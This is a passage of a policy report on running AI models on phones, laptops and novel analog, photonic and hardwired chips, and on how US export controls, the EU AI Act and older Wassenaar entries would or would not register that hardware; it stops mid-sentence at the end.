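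An analog chip that stores the weights in its arrays adds memory, but not much so far. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest programmable in-memory chips of this kind at under 100 million weights.

Software has done more to raise the limit. One method is the mixture-of-experts design used in MiniCPM5, which has 15 billion weights but needs only 2.77 billion for each token. The phone in the table could read those 2.77 billion about 55 times per second. However, all 15 billion take up 7.5 of the 8 gigabytes allowed, which leaves little room for the conversation. The design therefore helps most on machines that have plenty of memory but read it slowly.

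Storing each weight in fewer bits helps with both limits. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, which take up 142 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a version that stores most of them at about 2 bits. This shrinks the model to roughly 70 gigabytes, so it can run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.6 27B takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 18 at 4 bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes how the company compressed it to 3.9 gigabytes by allowing each weight only two values, with scaling factors shared between groups of weights. That version fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.

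Compression this severe can damage a model. A user who tested a different 1-bit model, a version of Qwen3.8 27B, describes the result as "brain damage" in TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026). The number of weights is a poor guide to capability at very low precision. The same caution applies to Edge0's (2026) claim that its 145-billion-weight model runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens per second, with peak memory use of 29 gigabytes. Even if the weights filled all of that memory, each would have only 1.6 bits, so the software must either compress the model very heavily or leave part of it on the laptop's drive.

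Models of the same size have also improved. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index in April 2026. Four months later its successor scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, possibly on a slightly different version of the tests. Someone already running the older model could have gained that improvement by downloading the new one. Memory bandwidth improves more slowly. According to 爱范儿, Apple's basic M5 laptop chip reads 153 gigabytes per second, and the company is aiming for 240 with the M7, two generations later.

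### What longer thinking can add

A device can also get better answers from the same model by doing more inference for each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem several times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the device can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts works is

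1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed about 88% of the time. Retrying works well for programs, which the device can run and test, but badly for questions whose answers are hard to check. It also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time or has never learned a fact it needs.

Cybersecurity tasks suit this approach because it is usually obvious whether an attack worked. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that measured tasks by how long they take human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it retry its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

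Long tasks are slow on this hardware. A device that produces 20 tokens per second would need almost six days to write 10 million tokens, although a budget of that size usually includes input tokens, which the device reads faster. When Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B, at its default setting, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it took 21 minutes. The model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and a 3,223-token answer, or about 20 tokens per second.

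Benchmark scores don't reflect how many tokens a model generates to earn them. Qwen3.8 27B generated 160 million tokens to score 52 on the index, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. One laptop running at 20 tokens per second would need about three months to generate that many. MiniCPM5 averages 84,000 tokens per task, which would take 70 minutes at that speed. A phone that matches an old data-centre model on a benchmark may therefore be far less useful when its owner is waiting for an answer.

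Longer reasoning also uses more memory, because every reasoning token adds to the stored conversation. Willison's software allowed 8,192 tokens by default, and the model used them up while reasoning about simple problems. Artificial Analysis caps its main phone tests at 16,000 tokens and counts how often a model runs out before it finishes.

Slow devices can still do work that nobody is waiting for. The TerminalBytes user left Qwen3.8 27B running in the background for ten days, summarising news feeds and filing scanned documents. Someone looking for security flaws could also leave a machine running for weeks. Laptops making separate attempts don't need to communicate, so 100 laptops could make 100 attempts in the time one laptop takes to make one.

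### Chips with the model built in

A manufacturer can avoid reading weights from memory by building them into the chip. Multiplying by a fixed number also takes much less circuitry than multiplying by an arbitrary one. If weights have 4 bits, for example, only 16 values are possible, so a designer can connect all the inputs that share a weight to the same adder and multiply their sum once. Each input's wiring then determines its weight. Suppose inputs of 2 and 4 both have a weight of 2, and inputs of 3 and 1 both have a weight of −1. The circuit adds 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 1 = 4, then calculates 2 × 6 − 4 = 8.

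The start-up Taalas has built a digital chip of this kind, called HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B fixed in the hardware. Wright and colleagues report that it generates around 10,000 tokens per second for each user, about ten times as fast as a GPU running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. At that speed, MiniCPM5's 84,000 tokens would take about 8 seconds, so a chip like this could make long reasoning practical on a device. A research design called HNLPU puts the weights in the chip's metal wiring, and its designers predict about 1,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. HC1's tenfold figure is better evidence because that chip has been built.

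Wright and colleagues point out that a hardwired chip still has to store and move the KV cache and the changing numbers used in attention. Size is also an obstacle, because HC1 measures about 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. At the same density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about nine such chips and one with a trillion would need 125. A phone-sized chip of 100 square millimetres would hold about 1 billion weights.

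Wright and colleagues propose a more radical version that uses analog physics. A tiny pattern inside a block of glass would bend light passing through it to perform most of the network's calculation, including the nonlinear steps. They assume each weight takes up about one cubic wavelength, so with 1-micrometre light, a trillion weights would fit in 1 cubic centimetre. If this worked, it would remove the memory limit that keeps the largest models out of small devices. But the proposal still rests on rough calculations, and the modulators and detectors around the glass would also take up space and use energy.

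The model in each of these chips is fixed at manufacture. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 19 on an index in Epoch AI's data, while a model of the same size from May 2025 scored 42. A laptop owner could switch to the newer model, but an HC1 owner would have to buy another chip. Wright and colleagues think manufacturers could issue new hardware about once a year, at the pace of major model releases. They also expect programmable circuits beside the fixed model to adapt it to particular tasks.

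The developer could not repair or withdraw the built-in model either. If researchers discovered that it gave dangerous instructions, the maker could stop selling the chip and perhaps add a filter to the software around it, but chips already sold would keep working offline. Downloaded weights are just as hard to recall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that no laboratory can enforce safeguards on them, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. Fixed weights could make it harder to train refusals out of a model, because users could not change most of it, but clever prompts might still get around the refusals.

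### Pooling many devices

A group of devices can run a model that none of them could hold alone. As with the NorthPole cards, each device stores some of the layers and passes a few kilobytes per token to the next. But each token has to visit every device in turn, and the network delays add up:

time per token = total computing time + number of devices × network delay.

At 4 bits, a model with a trillion weights would fit on five laptops with 128 gigabytes each. If the laptops were in different homes with a typical delay of 50 milliseconds between them, network delay alone would add a quarter of a second per token, limiting output to 4 tokens per second. With 8 gigabytes free on each phone, the same model would need 63 phones and more than 3 seconds per token. Faster chips would not reduce these network delays. On a local network with a delay of 1 millisecond, network delay would add only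 5 milliseconds per token for the five laptops, so a pool inside one office is much more practical than one spread over a country.

The best-known public system for running one large model across many people's devices is Petals, which appeared in 2022. Volunteers' GPUs jointly ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, at about one token per second, and later ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at up to six. These speeds are usable, but a 27-billion-weight model on a single laptop is now faster and probably better than either. Pooled devices are more useful when each runs its own copy of a small model and handles separate tasks or attempts, because very little data then has to cross the network.

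Training is harder to spread out than inference because the devices have to exchange gradients at every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, the gradients are 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need about 53 minutes to send them, and training takes many thousands of steps. The usual solution is for each site to train its own copy for perhaps 100 steps and then send only the total change, at 8 bits per weight. That cuts the average traffic 400-fold, so the same connection would need about 8 seconds of upload time per step.

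In late 2024, Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. In March 2026, the Templar project published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that training took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a thousandth of public estimates for the largest training runs of 2025.

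These runs show that developers can train fairly large models without one big cluster, but participants used machines with several data-centre GPUs, not phones or laptops, because each site needed enough memory for a whole copy of the model and its training records. Splitting one copy between small devices would reduce the memory each one needs. Pluralis Research tried this in 2025 with Node0, a model of 7.5 billion weights that people could help train with gaming GPUs. Devices that share a copy have to exchange results during every step, so slow connections slow training much more than when each site has its own copy.

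Reinforcement learning suits scattered devices better, because most of its running time can be spent generating answers, which is inference. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model released in May 2025, was trained this way. Contributors around the world generated answers and sent them back as small text files, and a central group of GPUs updated the weights. Contributors then had to download the new weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That takes about 85 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so contributors often worked with slightly outdated weights. A chip with hardwired weights could not take part in this kind of training for long, because it could never load an update.

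## Would today's rules register a shift into such hardware?

A phone or laptop that runs an open-weight model appears in very few official records, whatever kind of chip it uses. The main US rule on AI chips is based on how much arithmetic a single chip can do, and low-power chips usually do too little to be covered. The EU's threshold for models is based on training computation, and models small enough for personal devices usually fall below it. Older export lists cover "neural computers" and "optical computers" at any speed, but their definitions fit today's chips poorly.

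### How the United States rates a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It gives every controlled item a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulations, defines a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

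MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of MACs the chip can do per second, in trillions. A MAC counts as two operations, so the TOPS figure on a datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip with 600 TOPS at 8 bits therefore has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip with 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

A chip that works at several precisions is assessed at the one that gives the highest TPP. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count. The H100's rating of 3,958 TOPS includes that gain. Without it, the H100 does about 1,979 TOPS at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 15,800.

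The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors counts. These transistors stand up from the silicon surface, and manufacturers use them in processes from about 16 nanometres down. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

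| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The most important exemption for small devices is in Note 2 to 3A090, which excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres. Consumer chips above 4,800 are still covered, although exporters can ship some of them under licence exceptions.

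### What changed in 2026

That wording is from August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the surrounding rules on 19 November. BIS's summary describes four changes, none of them to the TPP formula or the thresholds:

- Exporters need a licence to supply listed chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
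- Exports of listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies with US headquarters.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not a controlled one.
- BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced.

The data-centre rule closes a gap in the earlier controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s.

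BIS wants to stop these companies from running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule covers inference. But it applies only to chips that the export list already controls. Ten million laptops with Qualcomm's 80-TOPS chip would have a combined TPP of 6.4 billion at 8 bits, more than 500 times the threshold, yet none of them would count toward it. Although they could not work together like a data centre, they could run millions of separate copies of a model.

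The AI Diffusion Rule had also created an entry for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The entry left out open-weight models, which are the ones people download to their own devices, so its removal makes little difference to this kind of shift.

Earlier changes in 2026 affected who can receive listed chips. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Holland & Knight (2026) report that in June BIS confirmed that listed chips still need a licence when the buyer's parent company is based in China or another embargoed country. In July, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favourable country group.

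### Applying the test to the EN100

EnCharge's analog EN100 shows how the tests work. Its 200-TOPS rating has no stated precision, so the 8 bits used here are an assumption.

1. The TPP is 200 × 8 = 1,600, exactly the lowest figure in the table.
2. The chip uses a 16-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so its area counts. If the die is smaller than about 270 square millimetres, its density is at least 5.92 and it meets the test for 3A090.a. Between 270 and 500 it meets the test for 3A090.b, and above 500 it meets neither.
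3. EnCharge markets the chip for laptops, workstations and edge systems. With a TPP below 4,800, it is therefore exempt under Note 2.

The chip's card is only 22 millimetres wide, so the die is probably smaller than 270 square millimetres. If so, only the exemption keeps the EN100 out of 3A090.a, and the same chip marketed for servers would be covered.

The chip's TPP would also be below 4,800 under other assumptions about precision. If the 200 TOPS are for 4-bit numbers, the TPP is 800. If the chip does 200 TOPS at 8 bits by splitting each multiplication into four 4-bit ones, BIS could count 800 TOPS at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 3,200. EnCharge's workstation card has about 1,000 TOPS in total, but BIS rates each chip separately, and each of the card's four chips would have a TPP of about 2,000.

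Other low-power chips are mostly much further from the limits, as this comparison at 8 bits shows:

| Chip | Type | TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1 | Analog | 25 | 200 |
| Hailo-8 | Digital | 26 | 208 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Neuromorphic | About 30 | About 240 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | Digital | 80 | 640 |
| EnCharge EN100 | Analog | 200 | 1,600 |
| Axelera Metis | Digital | 214 | 1,712 |
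| Nvidia H100 | Digital | 1,979 | About 15,800 |

These chips are below a TPP of 4,800 because they are small, and today's rules register the digital ones no more easily than the analog ones. Much more efficient chips would change this, because the limit is on total performance. Reaching a TPP of 4,800 takes 600 TOPS at 8 bits, which needs 25 watts at the EN100's 24 TOPS per watt. At the 120 TOPS per watt that Mythic advertises, it would need only 5 watts, which a laptop can supply. The 100,000-TOPS car chip that Honda and Mythic are aiming for would have a TPP about 50 times the H100's.

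TPP can also understate how fast a chip runs a language model. Taalas's hardwired HC1 generates 10,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model, which takes about 80 trillion MACs per second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 1,280, below every limit in the table and about a twelfth of the H100's. TPP leaves out memory speed, which limits how fast GPUs can do this task. HC1's peak may be higher if it can serve several users at once.

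The density test works oddly for analog chips on older processes. A planar chip has no countable area to divide its TPP by, so in practice only the 4,800 TPP limit can apply. A package that combines old and new silicon can instead have a high density, because only the newer die's area counts. Mythic's planned Vanguard, for example, will combine a 28-nanometre analog die with a 5-nanometre digital die. If such a package had a TPP of 2,000 and a digital die of 50 square millimetres, its density would be 40, about twice the H100's, even though the analog die did most of the arithmetic.

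### Is an analog array a digital processing unit?

All these calculations assume that arithmetic in an analog array counts, but the entry is unclear on this point. It covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that have the listed TPP. An analog array multiplies with currents or charge, so on a narrow reading it is not a digital processing unit, and only MACs in the chip's digital circuits would count. The EN100's TPP would then be far below 1,600, and even a very powerful analog chip could stay outside 3A090.

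Other parts of the text support a broader reading. The formula adds up TPP over "all processing units", without the word "digital", and the text defines a MAC by its mathematics (D = A × B + C), regardless of how the chip carries it out. Every analog AI chip also contains some digital processing units. Note 3 lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that the entry includes, but d-Matrix and Axelera make fully digital in-memory processors, so the note could refer only to digital ones. A related entry, 4A090, covers analog computers by name, but only if they contain a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.

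The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but the broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a buyer who wants to run a large model gets the same use from a MAC however the chip performs it. BIS can answer such questions with a formal classification if an exporter asks for one. So far the issue matters little for edge chips, since Note 2 exempts them on either reading.

Note 2 would not exempt photonic processors, because their makers aim them at data centres. Lightmatter's processor does 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. That is a TPP of about 1,050 if Lightmatter counted a MAC as two operations, or about 2,100 if it counted it as one. Only the second figure is above 1,600, and only if multiplication by light counts at all. Note 3 does not mention photonic chips, but its list is not exhaustive.

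### What chip factories have to presume

A factory that makes chips for other companies often cannot tell how fast they will be. BIS (2025) explained that customers may misstate a chip's performance, that contracts may prevent the factory from studying the design, and that another company may later package the die into something more powerful. BIS therefore introduced a presumption in January 2025. If a logic chip uses a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors, the factory and the packaging company must treat it as a 3A090.a chip for data centres unless one of these conditions holds:

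- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised confirms that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count because factories and packaging companies can check them without relying on the designer. It had previously told factories to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but found that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits.

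Most edge chips would fall well below the limit of 30 billion transistors. A factory can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. At 16 nanometres the density is roughly 30 million per square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors would need about 1,000 square millimetres, more than standard equipment can print in one piece. The EN100 must therefore be under the limit unless it combines several dies. Apple's M4, a laptop chip made on a much newer process, has 28 billion transistors. The electronics in Lightmatter's photonic processor contain about 50 billion, so its factory would need confirmation from Lightmatter as an approved or authorised designer.

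The presumption does leave a record of some small chips, because an authorised designer must give its factory information that the factory then reports to BIS. Until 31 December 2026, any designer based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can become authorised by agreeing to provide this information. From January 2027, a designer must also have applied for approval, and its authorised status ends 180 days after the application. BIS had planned this change for April 2026 but postponed it (BIS, 2026).

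Since November, a designer's location has mattered more. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the factory or packaging company if they or their parent company are based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in the five countries newly subject to licences. Small designers without BIS approval had been the main users of these counts. A start-up in Singapore that designed a modest 16-nanometre chip for earbuds would now need BIS's approval to overcome the presumption, while a similar start-up in the Netherlands would not.

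The presumption does not apply to planar chips made on older processes, such as TetraMem's 22-nanometre chip and the 28-nanometre MEGATRON test chip. US control over these processes is also weaker. BIS justifies its authority over foreign factories partly by pointing out that advanced chips are extremely hard to make without American technology, software and tools. This is less true of mature production lines, such as those that can make Anatrix's AX100 in China.

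### Older lists that cover neural and optical computers

Entry 4A004, by contrast, has no performance limit. It covers systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, along with components specially designed for them. Its wording is older than today's AI chips and comes from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The EU and the UK also base their dual-use lists on Wassenaar's, and both have a 4A004 entry with the same three categories and essentially the same definitions.

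The definition of a neural computer covers devices "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron" or a group of neurons. It distinguishes them by their "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" between their components based on previous data.

Of the chips discussed here, Loihi 2 probably comes closest to meeting the definition. Its circuits imitate spiking neurons, and it can change its own weights as data arrive. It is debatable whether it also changes the number of connections, although reducing a weight to zero has much the same effect as removing the connection. SynSense's Speck also imitates neurons, but it runs networks that developers have already trained, so it seems to meet only half the definition. The EN100 and Mythic's M1 keep their weights fixed during use and do not imitate neurons. A GPU can train a neural network, but software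 changes the weights and the hardware is general-purpose.

The rules define an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose "computational logic elements" are "based on directly coupled ...". Lightmatter's Passage is clearly outside this definition because it only moves data. The photonic processors are harder to classify. In an interferometer mesh, light passes directly from one component to the next, and the components do the multiplication. But in nearly all of these processors, electronics handle the nonlinear step between layers and much of the control. A mesh qualifies if "logic elements" means the parts that multiply, but hardly any current product qualifies if the term means something like optical transistors.

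Another old entry, 3A001.a.9, covers "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them. Read literally, it would include the AI processor in almost every new phone, so regulators presumably mean something narrower.

These entries could therefore cover some very weak chips and miss much stronger ones. A neuromorphic chip that uses less than a milliwatt could be listed because it learns on its own, while an analog chip with thousands of times its performance is left off. This approach helps in noticing new kinds of hardware early, but it gives almost no indication of how much AI capability a shipment contains.

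### Thresholds for models

The threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, applies to training, whatever chip the model later runs on. It misses models on personal devices mainly because they are small. At six operations per weight per token, 15 trillion tokens of training text would give these totals for models that use every weight:

| Weights | Training operations | Share of the EU threshold |
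|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7% |
| 27 billion | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 24% |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 63% |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 365% |

Reinforcement learning and longer training can raise these totals. But small models keep improving, so models below the threshold can become more capable without any new hardware.

The Act still covers some smaller models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. Its guidelines also treat most language models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation, with exemptions for many open-weight models. These duties fall on the model's developer and don't require anyone to report which hardware the model runs on or how many devices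 have a copy.

### The argument that thresholds do not fit neuromorphic chips

Kashif and colleagues argue that AI regulation rests on three assumptions that fail for neuromorphic chips: that more floating-point operations mean more capability, that auditors can inspect fixed weights, and that training data are separate and documented. These chips may, for example, keep learning from whatever their sensors pick up.

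The AI Act's wording gives some support to the first point, because it defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers. Spiking chips mostly use integers, and an analog array multiplies currents, so training done entirely on such hardware might not count. The flaw is more in the EU's definition than in thresholds as such, since the revoked US order and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both set their limits in "integer or floating-point operations". The US export rule bases TPP on a chip's theoretical peak, so a spiking chip gets the same rating however few spikes it processes. Kashif and colleagues warn that export controls may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. The 3A090 control probably does miss them, but Loihi 2's TPP of about 240 would be too low to trigger it in any units.

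The paper's main evidence is weaker. It comes from IBM's test of a 3-billion-weight model on NorthPole and an H100. Kashif and colleagues conclude that rules that count operations miss NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency. That figure, as explained earlier, rests on an unequal comparison. They also estimate from "synaptic events" that NorthPole needed about a hundredth as many operations as the H100. But NorthPole has no spikes, and a dense model with 3 billion weights takes about 3 billion MACs per token on either chip. NorthPole uses less energy per operation, but compute thresholds are not meant to measure energy use.

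Kashif and colleagues also mistakenly describe FLOPs as operations per second, although the EU threshold counts total operations over all of training. They list the 2023 US executive order and a Canadian bill as binding law, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the bill never passed.

Their concern about learning after deployment is better founded. The AI Act counts computation that developers use to improve a model before deployment, so it leaves out the computation a chip uses to learn afterwards. For a single small chip, that amount is negligible, because one doing 30 trillion operations per second without pause would need more than 10,000 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But learning on the device could still change how a medical monitor or a vehicle behaves, and the documentation would then describe weights that the device no longer has.

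The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems expressly cover systems that keep learning after sale, so Kashif and colleagues go too far in concluding that audit and certification become obsolete in these cases. A provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within those limits do not require a new assessment. Checking that a device has stayed within the limits would be difficult, particularly if its maker gave it no way to record or export its weights.

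## Why would dispersed inference hardware be harder to track than training clusters, and what could be done?

Officials wrote most rules on AI hardware with data centres in mind. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control AI through large clusters of chips: the clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can deny people access to them, their computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies make the chips. Small devices are hard to detect and hard to keep from people, and their total computing power gives little idea of what they can do. Governments can still exert some control through the supply chain, but less than they can over data-centre chips.

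### The same power in one building or 12 million

A large data centre draws around 100 megawatts, enough to run about 12 million of EnCharge's EN100 cards at 8.25 watts each. The table compares these cards with H100s, assuming 1,400 watts per H100 to allow for servers and cooling.

| | H100s in a data centre | EN100 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 71,000 | About 12 million |
| Combined TPP at 8 bits | 1.1 billion | 19 billion |
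| Combined memory | 5.7 petabytes | 390 petabytes |
| Combined memory speed | 240 petabytes per second | 820 petabytes per second |
| Locations | 1 | Up to 12 million |

The figures are ratings, and they leave out the power of the computer that each card plugs into.

A 100-megawatt site needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Hiding one is possible but expensive. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could disguise a large cluster as part of an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near the Three Gorges Dam. An EN100 card, by contrast, uses about as much power as an LED bulb. Running all year, it would use 72 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of what a typical American home uses.

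Manufacturers know roughly how many devices they sell, but not which ones run a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues write that running a single copy of a model takes so little computing power that finding the computers doing it is extremely difficult. People can also pass the weights on by hand, which leaves no central record.

**Exclusion.** A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the same paper, makes this point in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, where he calls the cloud "another choke point". A laptop's owner can resell it or disconnect it from the internet.

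A few unusual designs are easier to control than a laptop. The company running a Netcast server can stop sending the weights, and the maker of a hardwired chip like Taalas's HC1 knows from its sales records which model each buyer has.

**Measurement.** Cloud providers bill by the chip and the hour, so they already know how much computing each customer uses. For scattered devices, total computing capacity is easy to calculate but nearly meaningless. The 12 million cards could in theory carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, in about 11.5 hours. But nobody could train a frontier model that way, because EnCharge designed the arrays for inference and home internet connections are far too slow for combining gradients.

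The total is also a poor guide to inference, because memory limits leave an EN100's arrays almost entirely idle while it generates text. A more useful estimate would multiply the number of devices that can hold a given model by their speed. But outsiders would not know how often the owners used them, and a card used for an hour a day does one twenty-fourth of the work of one that runs constantly.

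### How concentrated the supply chain is

Sastry and colleagues' claim that the chip supply chain is concentrated applies only to high-end chips, which they define as those made on processes of 7 nanometres or below. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns.

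Planar chips do not need ASML's most advanced machines. UMC in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries in the United States, and SMIC and Hua Hong in China all offer processes of around 28 nanometres. China probably has about a third of the world's capacity for mature processes. An analog chip made on one of these lines could therefore avoid both TSMC and ASML's most advanced machines.

High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck for data-centre chips, since SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Edge chips use ordinary phone memory or store the model's weights in their own arrays. The same three companies make most phone memory, but it goes into more than a billion phones a year, so an order for a few million AI devices would not stand out.

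Still, the more powerful edge chips often depend on advanced factories. The EN100, TetraMem's MLX300 and the digital half of Mythic's Vanguard all use processes of 16 nanometres or below. Chips that use only older processes mostly run small models for sound or simple vision.

The machines inside older factories also come from few countries. According to *Beyond Chips*, a policy overview from the American Action Forum, the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. Governments could therefore restrict equipment if they could not restrict chips. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would limit sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The act would have less effect on the machines Chinese factories already own, which can run for decades.

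Flash-based analog chips have their own bottleneck because Witmem and Mythic both rely on flash technology from Microchip, an American company. However, a Chinese manufacturer could develop a substitute.

The amount of silicon could also reveal a shift. At the density of the MEGATRON test chip, a model with 27 billion weights would need about 17,800 square millimetres of silicon, a quarter of a standard wafer. Putting that model into 12 million devices would take about 3 million wafers. A large factory processing 50,000 wafers a month would need five years to make them, and its managers and equipment suppliers would notice. Putting a 2.5-million-weight image classifier into the same number of devices would take about 300 wafers, too few for anyone to notice.

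### China's position

CSIS expects China to invest where American controls are weak or absent, and names neuromorphic computing and graphene as examples. Some Chinese activity supports this. Witmem has sold analog chips in volume, Anatrix can make the AX100 on mature lines, and the photonic training experiment took place at Xidian University.

These chips do not yet offer a way around the controls on data-centre chips, because they only do narrow jobs. CSIS gives no example of a neuromorphic chip running a large model.

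China's conventional chips are further along. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips in 2022 with older machines, by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators, against 14.3 million in the United States. About 1.9 million of China's would be Huawei chips, and the rest would be Nvidia chips weakened to meet export rules. The CSIS paper argues that totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place to train a leading model. Millions of analog devices would hardly help with that.

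Planar chips could still be useful for running AI models. If Chinese companies learned to make cheap ones that run good models, they could sell them at home and abroad without US approval. US agencies have little power over a planar chip that a Chinese company designs and SMIC manufactures, and they are unlikely to see the order.

### The case that these chips change little

Many people who work on compute governance would say that dispersed inference hardware is a smaller problem than it sounds, because developers still train the strongest models on large clusters. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governments cannot find every copy of a model, and conclude that regulators should watch its development instead. If officials can see the training run, they can require tests and safeguards before any copy reaches a phone.

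Sastry and colleagues don't expect edge chips to suit the most powerful models, which need many closely linked chips to serve large numbers of users. They do expect a lot of inference to happen on devices, but spread over so many owners that no one person could control most of it. A criminal with 10 laptops can do some harm, but has far less computing power than a company with 70,000 GPUs.

Ordinary digital devices can already run open-weight models, so governments have this tracking problem whether or not analog chips succeed. Better efficiency may matter little on a machine that plugs into the wall. Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts and generates 20 tokens per second, or 1.5 joules per token. Ten million tokens, enough for many attempts at a difficult hacking task, would cost about 42 cents in electricity. A chip ten times as efficient would save 38 cents. It would not finish sooner unless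 it also read the weights from memory faster.

Storing the weights in analog arrays would solve the memory problem, but it is expensive. If a finished 28-nanometre wafer costs roughly $3,000, the quarter of a wafer needed for 27 billion weights costs $750, not counting packaging, defects or digital circuits. Ordinary phone memory for the same weights has usually cost well under $100.

I find most of this argument convincing for laptops and desktop computers.

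It is weaker for devices that run on small batteries, which can do their job at all only if they are efficient enough. A cheap sensor that could recognise faces or transcribe speech for months without charging would make covert surveillance much easier, and it would not need a large model.

The argument also depends on someone being able and willing to regulate training. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so an American or European regulator may not see a model until it appears online. Anyone who downloads it can then get better results through longer reasoning, which no training threshold covers.

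Four facts would do the most to decide between the two views:

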